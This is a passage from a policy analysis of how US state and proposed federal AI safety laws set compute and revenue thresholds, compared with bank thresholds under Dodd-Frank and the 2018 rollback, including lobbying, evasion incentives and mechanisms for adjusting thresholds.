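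Developers can also avoid a large training run by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the same company trains both, the large model already makes it a frontier developer. But the small one is not a "frontier model", so the company can release it without a transparency report, and California only encourages it to report safety incidents involving such models. A company that distills someone else's model may never come under the law. New York's law originally covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision.

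Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models perform better when they use more computation on each question, so a user with enough money can get better answers from a model that stayed below the threshold. The laws in all three states address part of this problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training in which developers teach models to reason, but they don't count the compute used to answer questions.

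The state laws also exclude specialised models. They apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they don't cover a tool built solely to design proteins or viruses, however much compute is used to train it. They have no equivalent to the much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

### Which way should the number move?

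Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a legislator would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^27 over two years to keep it in the same position relative to the largest training runs. If efficiency improved threefold a year, keeping the threshold at the same level of capability would instead require lowering it to 1.1 × 10^25. After two years, the two figures would differ by a factor of about 140.

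Whether an AI threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. It should rise if the law is meant for the most advanced developers, and fall if the law is meant to cover every model that could help to kill many people. The most advanced developers are the first to discover new capabilities, they have the most money for safety work, and nobody yet knows what their next models will do. California's legislators chose to focus on these developers, at least for now. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that they wanted to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

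An older capability might become less dangerous as it spreads. Once companies know that AI can find a certain kind of software flaw, for instance, they can use AI to find and fix the flaws first. It would then make sense to raise the threshold and stop regulating models that have fallen behind. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take far longer to produce than copies of a model. A single compute threshold can't suit both kinds of risk. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this problem with a second test. It would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, however little compute the developer had used.

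There is at most a weak argument of this kind for lowering the bank threshold. Inflation usually strengthens the case for raising it. *Regulatory Tripwires*, the longer paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), gives an extreme example: banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1970, and the equivalent figure today would be over $80,000. Changes in banking can strengthen the case for a lower threshold, since faster withdrawals, as in the run on SVB, make a bank of a given size more fragile. But nobody has measured an effect large enough to justify cutting a bank threshold by two-thirds every year.

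A company that wants the compute threshold raised has a respectable argument, as the banks did, but its opponents have an equally technical one. The $500 million revenue threshold is more like the bank threshold. None of the three state laws adjusts it for inflation, and the AI industry's growth will probably push firms over it much faster than inflation will.

### Do firms stay below the line?

The Fed's staff study found signs that banks were staying just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) used this bunching to estimate what the rules cost.

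Alvero and colleagues treat the cost of crossing a threshold as a tax on profits. A bank that would naturally grow to slightly more than $10 billion can avoid the tax by staying at $10 billion, but it then loses the profit on the business it turns away. The further its natural size is above the threshold, the more profit it gives up. At some size the two costs are equal, and any bank naturally larger than that crosses the threshold and accepts the rules. Under the paper's assumptions about bank funding, the cost of the rules as a share of profits is

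cost = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the natural logarithm of that bank's natural size divided by the threshold. At the $10 billion threshold, the paper puts the largest bank that still holds back at about $11 billion. That makes d about 0.095 and the cost about 0.4 percent of profits. The cost is small because a bank that shrinks slightly gives up only its least profitable business.

Nobody can directly observe how large a bank would be without a threshold, so Alvero and colleagues inferred it. They assumed that bank sizes would otherwise follow a power law, in which larger banks are steadily rarer, and measured how many extra banks were just below each threshold. Before Dodd-Frank, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards, there were 0.42. They found no such change at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no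 important rule started, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the result.

Crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank an estimated 0.41 percent of yearly profits, and crossing $50 billion cost an estimated further 0.11 percent. A typical bank with $50 billion in assets earned about $800 million a year, so the two thresholds together cost it about $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. ICLE's paper attributes all of this to the $50 billion threshold, which accounts for only about $880,000 of it. Surveys of the industry gave much higher figures for the cost of Dodd-Frank as a whole, from 1.8 to 9.9 percent of profits. After the 2018 Act, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared, but this result is based on only one year of data.

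The estimate for $50 billion should be treated with caution because there were very few banks near that size and the method measures the cost only to a bank at the threshold. A bank with $120 billion in assets and a more complicated business might have paid proportionately more. But even on this low estimate, a single year above the $50 billion threshold would have cost more than SVB's three years of federal lobbying, which suggests that a rule does not have to be very expensive for a company to find it worth lobbying against.

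### Could AI developers do the same?

Some developers could easily stay below the compute threshold. They choose the size of a training run in advance, and a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut the run by a tenth with little effect on the model. The developer could also use a more efficient method or start from a distilled model.

But few developers would gain much from staying below the compute threshold. A small company that crosses it has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, and in California and New York it faces no civil penalty from the state if it fails to do so. A leading developer cannot stay below the threshold for long without falling behind. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a developer that stopped at 10^26 FLOP when its rivals were at the same level would be using a quarter of their compute after one year and a sixteenth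 after two. Better algorithms would not close the gap, because its rivals would have them too.

The incentive to stay below the compute threshold is strongest for a rich company that is not at the frontier. A large retailer or car maker with billions of dollars in revenue already exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, so its first model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all the heavier duties at once. It may not need the most capable model available, and could easily settle for one trained with slightly less compute. This would not necessarily be a bad result, because choosing a weaker model also reduces the risk somewhat, though less so if the company has used distillation to match a more capable one.

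Turning away business to stay below the revenue threshold would usually cost a company too much. A company with $490 million in revenue that turned away $50 million of new business would probably lose more than it saved on compliance, unless the new business earned almost no profit. Delaying revenue is cheaper. Because the test is based on calendar-year revenue, a company at $495 million in December could try to move a $10 million sale into January and postpone the heavier duties for 12 months. Accounting rules limit this, but a company has some control over when it signs contracts and launches products. It would gain less by splitting into several companies, since the laws count the revenue of every company under common control.

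If AI developers started bunching just below the threshold, outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks' published assets. There may be only a few dozen models near 10^26 FLOP, and the developers of many of them have not published how much compute they used. A model's FLOP count also depends on choices that the laws do not spell out, such as whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer could report 9 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith even if another counting method would put the model above the threshold.

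### The year's delay in the revenue test

A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP might earn $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It would not be a large frontier developer at any point in 2027, because its status under the laws that year depends on its 2026 revenue. If the $2 billion arrived evenly over the year, the company would pass the $500 million threshold at the end of March, nine months before the heavier duties began.

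On 1 January 2028 the company becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. In Illinois, the duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days after a company first qualifies, so it would start on 31 March 2028. By then the company might have spent a year selling one of the world's most widely used models without any legal duty to assess the model's catastrophic risks.

The delay is at most about a year, plus the 90 days for the audit, which is shorter than the delays that affected SVB. But at the rates used above, the largest training runs would use four times as much compute within a year, and each unit of compute would achieve about three times as much. SVB's growth was exceptional for a bank. It would also be unusual for a new AI company's revenue to rise twentyfold in a year, but legislators could more reasonably have expected that.

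The revenue test works even less well for a laboratory that has no revenue. Suppose investors give a new company $5 billion, and it spends most of the money on training a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company is a frontier developer, but because it sells nothing, it will not become a large one unless a company with enough revenue controls it. Investors' money is not revenue, and a large technology firm's minority stake would not normally amount to control.

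If this laboratory uses the model only for its own research, it has even fewer duties. In California, the transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and only large developers have to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state. The laboratory would have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it would not have to tell anyone what the model could do. This gap is odd because legislators wanted the law to cover risks from internal use, such as a model evading its developer's controls.

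In SB 53, legislators said the second threshold was meant to reach "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a poor proxy for resources in an industry where companies can raise billions before they sell anything. Spending on compute would be a better one. New York's law first defined large developers by their compute, which could have covered such a company, but the state replaced that test with California's revenue figure in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Bank assets have less of this problem, because a bank that raises $5 billion has $5 billion in assets immediately, whether or not it makes any money.

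### Where the comparison is weakest

Enhanced supervision limited what banks could do with their money, while the American AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The California legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore probably adds little to those companies' costs and gives them little reason to seek a higher threshold.

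A large AI developer must follow its framework as well as publish it, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't, which narrows the gap between its duties and those of a large bank. Legislators can also add heavier duties later without changing the threshold. Illinois, for example, copied California's two threshold figures and added a yearly audit. If other states or Congress add still more duties, companies will gain more from a higher threshold than they would today.

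Disclosure may also be the most important part of the banking case. The best-supported harm from the 2018 Act was that examiners paid less attention to SVB while its problems were still easy to fix. The closest equivalents to that scrutiny in AI are the regular reports on internal use and the Illinois audits, both of which depend on the revenue threshold. Raising that threshold would leave the government knowing less about the newly exempt companies. However, SVB's supervisors could, at least in principle, order the bank to act on what they found, whereas SB 53 gives a California official who reads a worrying summary no power to stop a company from using or releasing a model.

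The $50 billion threshold covered 38 banking companies, many of them ordinary regional banks. Probably far fewer companies exceed both AI thresholds, and nearly all of them are building the kind of model the laws are about. The banks' best argument was that their threshold covered firms it shouldn't have. That is not yet a good argument for AI developers in the United States, but it will become stronger if ordinary companies start training models above 10^26 FLOP.

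The biggest difference is in the harms. When SVB failed, the government protected its depositors, and the FDIC could recover the cost from other banks. The AI laws address incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. There is no fund to compensate the victims and, as Mehta points out, no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending. California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the law's damage threshold. Missing a dangerous developer could therefore do much more harm than missing a risky bank, which is a reason to accept more over-inclusion in AI than in banking.

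Legislators will find it hard to act on that reason, because the compliance costs of a low threshold are easier to see than the harm from one that is too high. Companies can add up what they spend on lawyers, reports and audits, and show a committee the total every year. The harm may not appear until something goes badly wrong. Wilmarth could point to firms that needed rescuing in 2008. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so someone arguing against a higher threshold has to rely on forecasts and tests of what models can do.

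## Has lobbying already moved AI thresholds?

Opposition from industry has already changed AI thresholds, but so far only before the laws took effect. In 2025, California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold while it was still a bill. In March 2026, New York's legislators rewrote the definitions in a law that had not yet taken effect. Congress raised the bank threshold in 2018 when it was already in force, but no state has done this with an AI threshold. Several proposals in Congress would override the state laws, which would be the closest equivalent. Step 5 of the argument, that lobbying can raise AI thresholds too, therefore has some support, although the wording around the numbers has often mattered more than the numbers.

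### How California's revenue threshold became $500 million

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which covered models trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. He objected, among other things, that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

When California's SB 53 came before the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July 2025, it had a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP and no test of a developer's size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Amendments on 5 September raised it to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* and dated 11 September, listed the higher revenue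 threshold among 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

The September amendments also created the two tiers of duties now in the law, so the change did not lighten the rules for everyone. The table compares developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer's annual revenue | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
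|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | No duties | Basic duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Over $500 million | Full duties, covering its general-purpose models of any size | Full duties, covering only its models above 10^26 FLOP |

The increase probably exempted no company that existed at the time. To benefit, a developer had to have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earned between $100 million and $500 million in 2025, the first year that counted. The companies widely thought to have trained models that large, such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, had revenue above that range. xAI's own sales were fairly small, but it had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and the law combines the revenue of companies under common control. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so there may have been an exception.

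Future start-ups gain more from the change, though perhaps not for long. The 2018 Act also raised its threshold fivefold. A bank growing by 7 percent a year takes about 24 years to become five times as large, while an AI company whose revenue triples every year takes about 18 months.

The last row of the table shows a less noticed change that helped the largest companies more. Under the July version, a developer with one model above 10^26 FLOP had to publish a transparency report for every new general-purpose model it released, however small. It also had to explain in its safety protocol how it decided to leave any model out. From September, legislators applied the same threshold to models as well as developers, so the duties covered only models that were themselves above 10^26 FLOP. A leading developer can therefore now release a small distilled model without a report.

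This change had a practical reason, since a big developer may release dozens of small models that could not cause a catastrophe. But the July version had already let developers exclude harmless models from their safety protocols if they explained how they chose which models to exclude. Legislators could have allowed the same for the transparency reports.

### Who asked for the changes?

The committee's list is good evidence that opposition led to the changes as a whole, but it does not show who wanted the $500 million figure. The main trade groups on record, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, instead argued in a joint letter that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model.

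The letter also quoted a warning from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom had commissioned after his veto. The report cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, such as its size, because they might miss small companies with dangerous models and might cover large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. The bill was meant to carry out the report's advice, but legislators departed from it by adding a revenue test.

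Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. The higher figure may therefore have been a concession to start-ups and their investors, or to legislators who worried about them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press), attributes the overall weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

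Large developers gained more from changes to the duties than from changes to the threshold. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. A company with billions of dollars in revenue will be above any revenue threshold that legislators are likely to choose, so it has little to gain from a higher one. The banks that campaigned before 2018 were mostly between the old threshold and the new one. Few AI companies are in that position yet.

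Not every change favoured the industry. Between July and September, legislators widened the definition of a catastrophic risk by lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

They also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer from 2027. The provision posed little risk to start-ups, because the attorney general could not have added poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law. California's technology department now advises the legislature each year instead, so any change to the definition needs a vote.

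The checks applied earlier to the bank threshold (the evidence for the change, who gained, and what replaced the lost duties) lead to different conclusions about different parts of SB 53. Neither committee analysis included evidence that $500 million was a better threshold than $100 million, so the increase is hard to call a correction. But few companies gained, if any, and those between the two thresholds kept basic duties, so the concession was fairly small. Removing duties for large developers' smaller models looks more like an exemption. It benefited existing companies at a time when better algorithms were already making small models more capable. The law now only encourages developers to report incidents involving those models.

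### New York's rewrite after signing

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text covered models that met a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million in compute, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in March 2026. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the amendments replaced the cost test and the coverage of distilled models with California's wording.

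This raised the threshold for some developers. The laboratory in the earlier example, which spent most of $5 billion on a model but had no revenue, would have been a large developer under New York's original text but now has only the basic duties. A company that distills someone else's frontier model was previously covered and is now exempt, unless it also trains a model above 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold fell for other developers. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $150 million and the price of computation falls by 30 percent a year. The same run would cost $105 million after one year and about $74 million after two. Under the original text, a developer could then have trained a model of that size with no duties, because the run would have cost less than $100 million. By then, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and that amount would keep growing by over 40 percent a year.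 The cost test would gradually have raised New York's compute threshold without further lobbying or votes.

Overall, the main threshold changed without becoming stricter or looser. Matching California also lets developers check one definition for both states. The loss of coverage for distilled models was a clear concession, because nothing replaced it. The cut in penalties was another. According to the California committee's September analysis, the version that New York's legislature passed had maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The amended maximums are a tenth of those amounts.

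The RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, so nobody lost a protection already in force. But New York's example shows that bargaining over a law can continue after a governor signs it.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, has asked Congress for a compute threshold lower than the states'. In June 2026, it published a framework that would require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

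The best-known objection came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. He wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he criticised the threshold again. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his argument that it would burden smaller firms and independent developers. The article put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

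Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is within reach of start-ups. By the Heim and Koessler figures used earlier, reaching it would take about 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed for a year, which a well-funded start-up can afford. "Most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration, though, because most technology companies build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. A law could cover many more of them if it also counted companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

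Sacks and Anthropic can each defend a different threshold because they want it to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models would now have to be above 10^27 FLOP. One meant to cover every model as capable as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have been in October 2023 would have to be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as calculated earlier. The first figure is more than 300 times the second.

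On the first view, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP extends the law to many companies that are not at the frontier, and even the states' 10^26 is out of date. On the second, 10^25 is a cautious correction. A second test based on a developer's revenue or spending would remove much of the disagreement, because legislators could then set a low compute threshold without imposing the heaviest duties on start-ups.

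### Do large developers benefit from a low threshold?

Sacks's complaint is also about motives. Rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a low threshold may protect them from competition. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called a later plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". On this view, the largest companies would keep a threshold low so that their rivals have to follow the rules too, whereas the usual worry is that they would lobby to raise it and escape the rules themselves.

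Large AI developers could plausibly benefit from rules that also apply to small ones. If a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while a developer with $20 billion would spend 0.01 percent. Smaller models also compete with the leading ones on price and speed, so a leading developer would gain something if its smaller rivals' costs rose.

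TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent some of the largest technology companies, complained in their letter on SB 53 that the bill left small developers out. This appears to support the charge, but both groups were asking for changes to a bill they did not support as written. They may have argued that it should cover more companies in order to make it less popular.

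Anthropic's record is mixed. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, shortly before it published its framework. But it supported SB 53 with the exemption for smaller companies, and its proposals would let the government block its models. Its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, would be above either compute threshold, so the lower one would do little to hold them back.

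Sacks has an interest too, because venture capitalists make money from the start-ups that a higher threshold would exempt. Neither side's interest settles where the threshold should be, just as the computer industry's interest did not settle the question of export controls in the 1990s. It would be more telling if a large developer asked for a low compute threshold, heavy duties and no allowance for small companies, because that combination would burden its rivals more than safety seems to require.

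### What the House bills would change

Two proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, keep the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP but change the tests of a company's size.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would count a company as a frontier developer only if it had over $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, and as a large one only if it had over $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the new $50 million minimum among the draft's main differences from the state laws, which have no minimum revenue for basic duties.

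The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. Its basic duties have no minimum revenue, but it adds two higher tiers, both based on the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer would have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A very large one would have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

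The table applies the size tests to four imaginary companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

| Company | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue and $5 billion in AI spending | Lower tier | Not covered | Lower of three tiers |
| Start-up with $100 million in revenue last year and $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Lower tier | Lower tier | Middle tier |
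| Car maker with $50 billion in revenue last year and $300 million in AI spending over three years | Upper tier | Upper tier | Lower of three tiers |
| Leading developer with $20 billion in revenue last year and $30 billion in AI spending over three years | Upper tier | Upper tier | Top tier |

The FRONTIER Act's tests fit the risk better than the states' do. They would spare the car maker the heaviest duties, which addresses one of the California report's warnings, and would apply more of those duties to the start-up. They would also reduce the delay in the states' revenue test, because a company's status would be decided each month instead of each calendar year. The laboratory with no revenue would still escape the upper tiers, however much it spent, because those tiers apply only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

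Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said it would cover only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That description fits the top tier, but the basic duties would apply to every developer above the compute threshold.

The bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. The factors to consider include better algorithms, although these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

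A developer that wanted a higher threshold could therefore ask one official to raise it, with public comment but without a vote in Congress. The banks had no such option for the Fed's stress tests before 2018. The official would still have to aim for thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk and leave out those who don't, so the official could not lawfully raise a threshold just as a favour. But if the evidence supported a lower threshold, only Congress could lower it.

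### Overriding thresholds that already apply

A company that dislikes a state's threshold does not need to get it raised if Congress stops the state from enforcing the law. The June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the ban would last three years and that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

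The FRONTIER Act is more targeted and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the act is aimed at.

For some companies, overriding the state laws would have the same effect as raising a threshold. California requires the car maker in the table to publish and follow a safety framework, which it would no longer have to do under the FRONTIER Act. Under the June draft, the laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from the federal duties and probably from California's basic duties too. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so either bill would remove duties that developers already have, as the 2018 Act did for banks.

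The leading developers would, however, face stricter rules than California's. Both bills add outside verification that California does not require, and the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance as written.

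Developers do not all want the same thing from a federal override of state AI rules. In June, when President Trump was urging Congress to replace state rules, Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). But Anthropic's own draft bill in October would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company admitted the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

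None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), a headline relaying a Punchbowl News report, attributed a delay in that bill to disagreements with Anthropic. If so, one company delayed a bill backed by the Senate majority leader. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for another law, including compulsory risk assessments and limits on the pace of development.

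The federal government has already abolished one AI threshold. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Revoking it removed the reporting duty, so he did not need to raise the threshold. The change followed an election, as the 2018 Act did.

### Money in AI politics

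Political spending on AI is far larger than the roughly $500,000 SVB spent on federal lobbying before the 2018 Act. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a network of political action committees called Leading the Future was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

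AI developers disagree openly about how much regulation there should be, and some of them spend money opposing each other. Anthropic, for example, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In banking, by contrast, the institutions that spoke publicly about the $50 billion threshold mostly wanted it raised or abolished.

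These sums do not show that money moved any particular threshold. Leading the Future has campaigned for a single national framework in place of different state laws, not for a particular FLOP or dollar threshold. Its spending therefore matters more to whether Congress overrides the state laws than to where a legislature sets a threshold. Legislators also adopted the $500 million figure in SB 53 in September 2025, so it was not a result of the 2026 elections.

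### Changing a bill and changing a law

The changes in California are weaker evidence for step 5 than they first appear. The $100 million figure was less than two months old when legislators replaced it, and it had never been law. Sponsors sometimes start with a strict proposal because they expect to bargain, so a number in a draft may not be anyone's considered view of where the risk begins. The change also did not take examiners away from a company, whereas SVB lost examiners after 2018.

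A bill is also usually easier to weaken than a law. Opponents of a bill only have to persuade enough legislators, or the governor, to hold out for changes. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto and had good reason to compromise on the next. Once a law is in force, a company that wants a higher threshold has to get a new law passed, or persuade an official who has the power to raise it. The banks asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015 but did not get it until 2018.

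However, it is not very reassuring that nobody has yet raised an AI threshold in force. SB 53 has applied for only 11 months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The $50 billion threshold was also unchanged 11 months after President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act.

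## Who should be able to change an AI threshold?

Under Step 6 of the argument, legislators should build AI laws to resist lobbying. Making a threshold hard to change would help, but a compute threshold that never moves goes out of date within a few years. It is probably best to let an agency move the number in either direction after publishing its evidence, and to keep the most expensive duties for a higher tier. The banking record only partly supports this. American regulators could have kept strict duties for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size but mostly did not, and some sensible-sounding safeguards would have made little difference at that bank.

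### Four ways to change a threshold

A legislature can change a threshold by passing a new statute, and an agency can change one by rule if a statute allows it. Indexing changes the threshold automatically in line with a published measure such as inflation or GDP. Designation lets a regulator apply the rules to particular firms or models below the threshold without changing it.

Passing a statute is usually the slowest way to change a threshold. Opponents have more chances to stop a bill than an agency rule, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, though a statute is harder to challenge in court afterwards. The process slows down companies that want a higher threshold, as it did the banks, which needed three years and an election, but it slows down everyone else just as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold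 meant to track capability will be 27 times too high after three years without a change.

A US federal agency has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, publish a final rule and then usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This takes anywhere from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. At the same rate of threefold a year, a threshold that took 18 months to adopt would be about five times too high on the day it took effect. Congress can set deadlines or limit the comment period. Agencies can also skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2023.

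Companies can also challenge an agency's definition in court. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a similar rule would be easier to overturn today. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by stating in the statute that the agency may set the number. They may also need to let the agency change what is measured, since an agency with the power to adjust a compute figure might not be able to replace compute with another measure.

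California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given a state agency too narrow a power to change which models the law covered. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, but it could not have changed a separate requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost $150 million, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $15 million, so the law would not have covered the smaller model even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

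An indexed threshold adjusts without further decisions by legislators, so companies' main chance to influence it is when legislators choose the measure it follows. Without an index, a dollar threshold slowly covers more firms. In 2010, Congress capped debit-card fees for banks with over $10 billion in assets. The International Center for Law & Economics counts roughly 130 institutions above that threshold now, up from about 80 at the start.

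H.R. 6553, a House bill, would index the bank thresholds. According to Congress Docket's *Periodic adjustments to thresholds to account for future increases*, a summary of part of the bill, regulators would raise the thresholds for enhanced supervision every five years, starting in 2031, in line with nominal GDP, and would never lower them. Amounts of at least $100 billion would round up to the nearest $50 billion, which could add almost $50 billion to a threshold. The table assumes that GDP grows by 4 percent a year and that regulators calculate each increase from the original threshold.

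| Threshold today | GDP growth alone, after five years | With rounding | GDP growth alone, after ten years | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $122 billion | $150 billion | $148 billion | $150 billion |
| $250 billion | $304 billion | $350 billion | $370 billion | $400 billion |

The rounding would bring some of the increase forward by about five years. During that time, a bank with $140 billion in assets would escape duties that GDP growth alone would not have removed. Lobbyists who cannot influence an index each year may still care a great deal about how Congress writes the rounding rule.

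SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. Doing the same for the revenue threshold in the state AI laws would be harmless, but it would do little to reduce the pressure for a higher figure. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million becomes about $580 million after five years, and a fast-growing AI company's annual revenue could grow by that difference in a few months.

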